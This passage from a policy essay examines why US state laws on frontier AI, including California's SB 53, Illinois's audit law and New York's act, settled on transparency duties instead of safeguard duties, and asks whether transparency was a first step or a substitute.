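- **The compute threshold.** Newsom signed SB 53 although it kept the threshold he had criticised in his veto message. The threshold alone therefore cannot have been decisive, though he may have minded it less once it triggered lighter duties.
- **Audits.** California dropped them in September 2025, and Illinois enacted them ten months later in a law otherwise very close to SB 53, with the same revenue threshold and still no federal statute. The companies' support, the governor and the year were different. An intrusive duty could pass, at least when it left the developer's own framework as the main standard.

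Every law that passed lets the developer decide how strict its precautions are, whereas both of the duties that failed would have let a court overrule that decision. The argument from ignorance strengthens the argument from liability here, because a company fears a judge's verdict more when nobody can tell it in advance what the judge will expect. This power to overrule developers seems to be what the industry resisted and the governors declined to impose. The threshold and the expert report made transparency duties easier to accept.

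This explanation is a judgment based on two failures, and Illinois cannot confirm it because legislators there never sent Pritzker a safeguard duty to sign or reject. Disclosure may also have wider political appeal. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that a Republican in Michigan had introduced an AI safety transparency bill. Fiefia's bill in Utah was also a Republican effort, and the Illinois House passed its act unanimously.

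### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters of SB 53 describe transparency as a first step. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "evidence-generating policy" that would help legislators aim later rules at the right problems. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. On this view, the next steps came quickly, with Illinois's audits and California's November recommendations.

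The sequence is real, but most of the evidence behind it came from sources other than SB 53. Outsiders learned about the Hugging Face breach from the two companies and from investigators whom OpenAI let in, not from a report under the law. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that helped write the law, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The law did contribute to the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, because critics could cite a legal duty as well as OpenAI's framework. It also gave other states a text to copy. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as an apparently coordinated set.

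A less charitable explanation is that transparency laws let politicians claim to have dealt with the problem. SB 53's central feature, as Bauer-Kahan described it in July 2025, is that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025). When Mission Local asked about the veto after the breach, Newsom's spokesperson replied that the question ignored SB 53. A common model can also become the most that states require. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks in bills from states as far apart as Michigan and Massachusetts, and companies can now oppose anything stricter as a departure from that consensus.

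The delay appears to be about two years. SB 1047's annual audits would have begun in January 2026, two years before those in Illinois. If California passes a safeguard law in 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 1047's main penalties would have started. A former OpenAI employee also estimated to Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

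But Newsom's veto of SB 1047, not SB 53, delayed safeguard duties in California. SB 53 could have displaced such a duty only if he had been willing to sign one in 2025, and he had just refused. Without SB 53, California would probably have passed no frontier AI law that year.

The charge that transparency duties replaced safeguard duties is stronger in New York. Both houses there had passed a safeguard duty, and Hochul used her bargaining power to replace it with a transparency law, though she might otherwise have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed California's.
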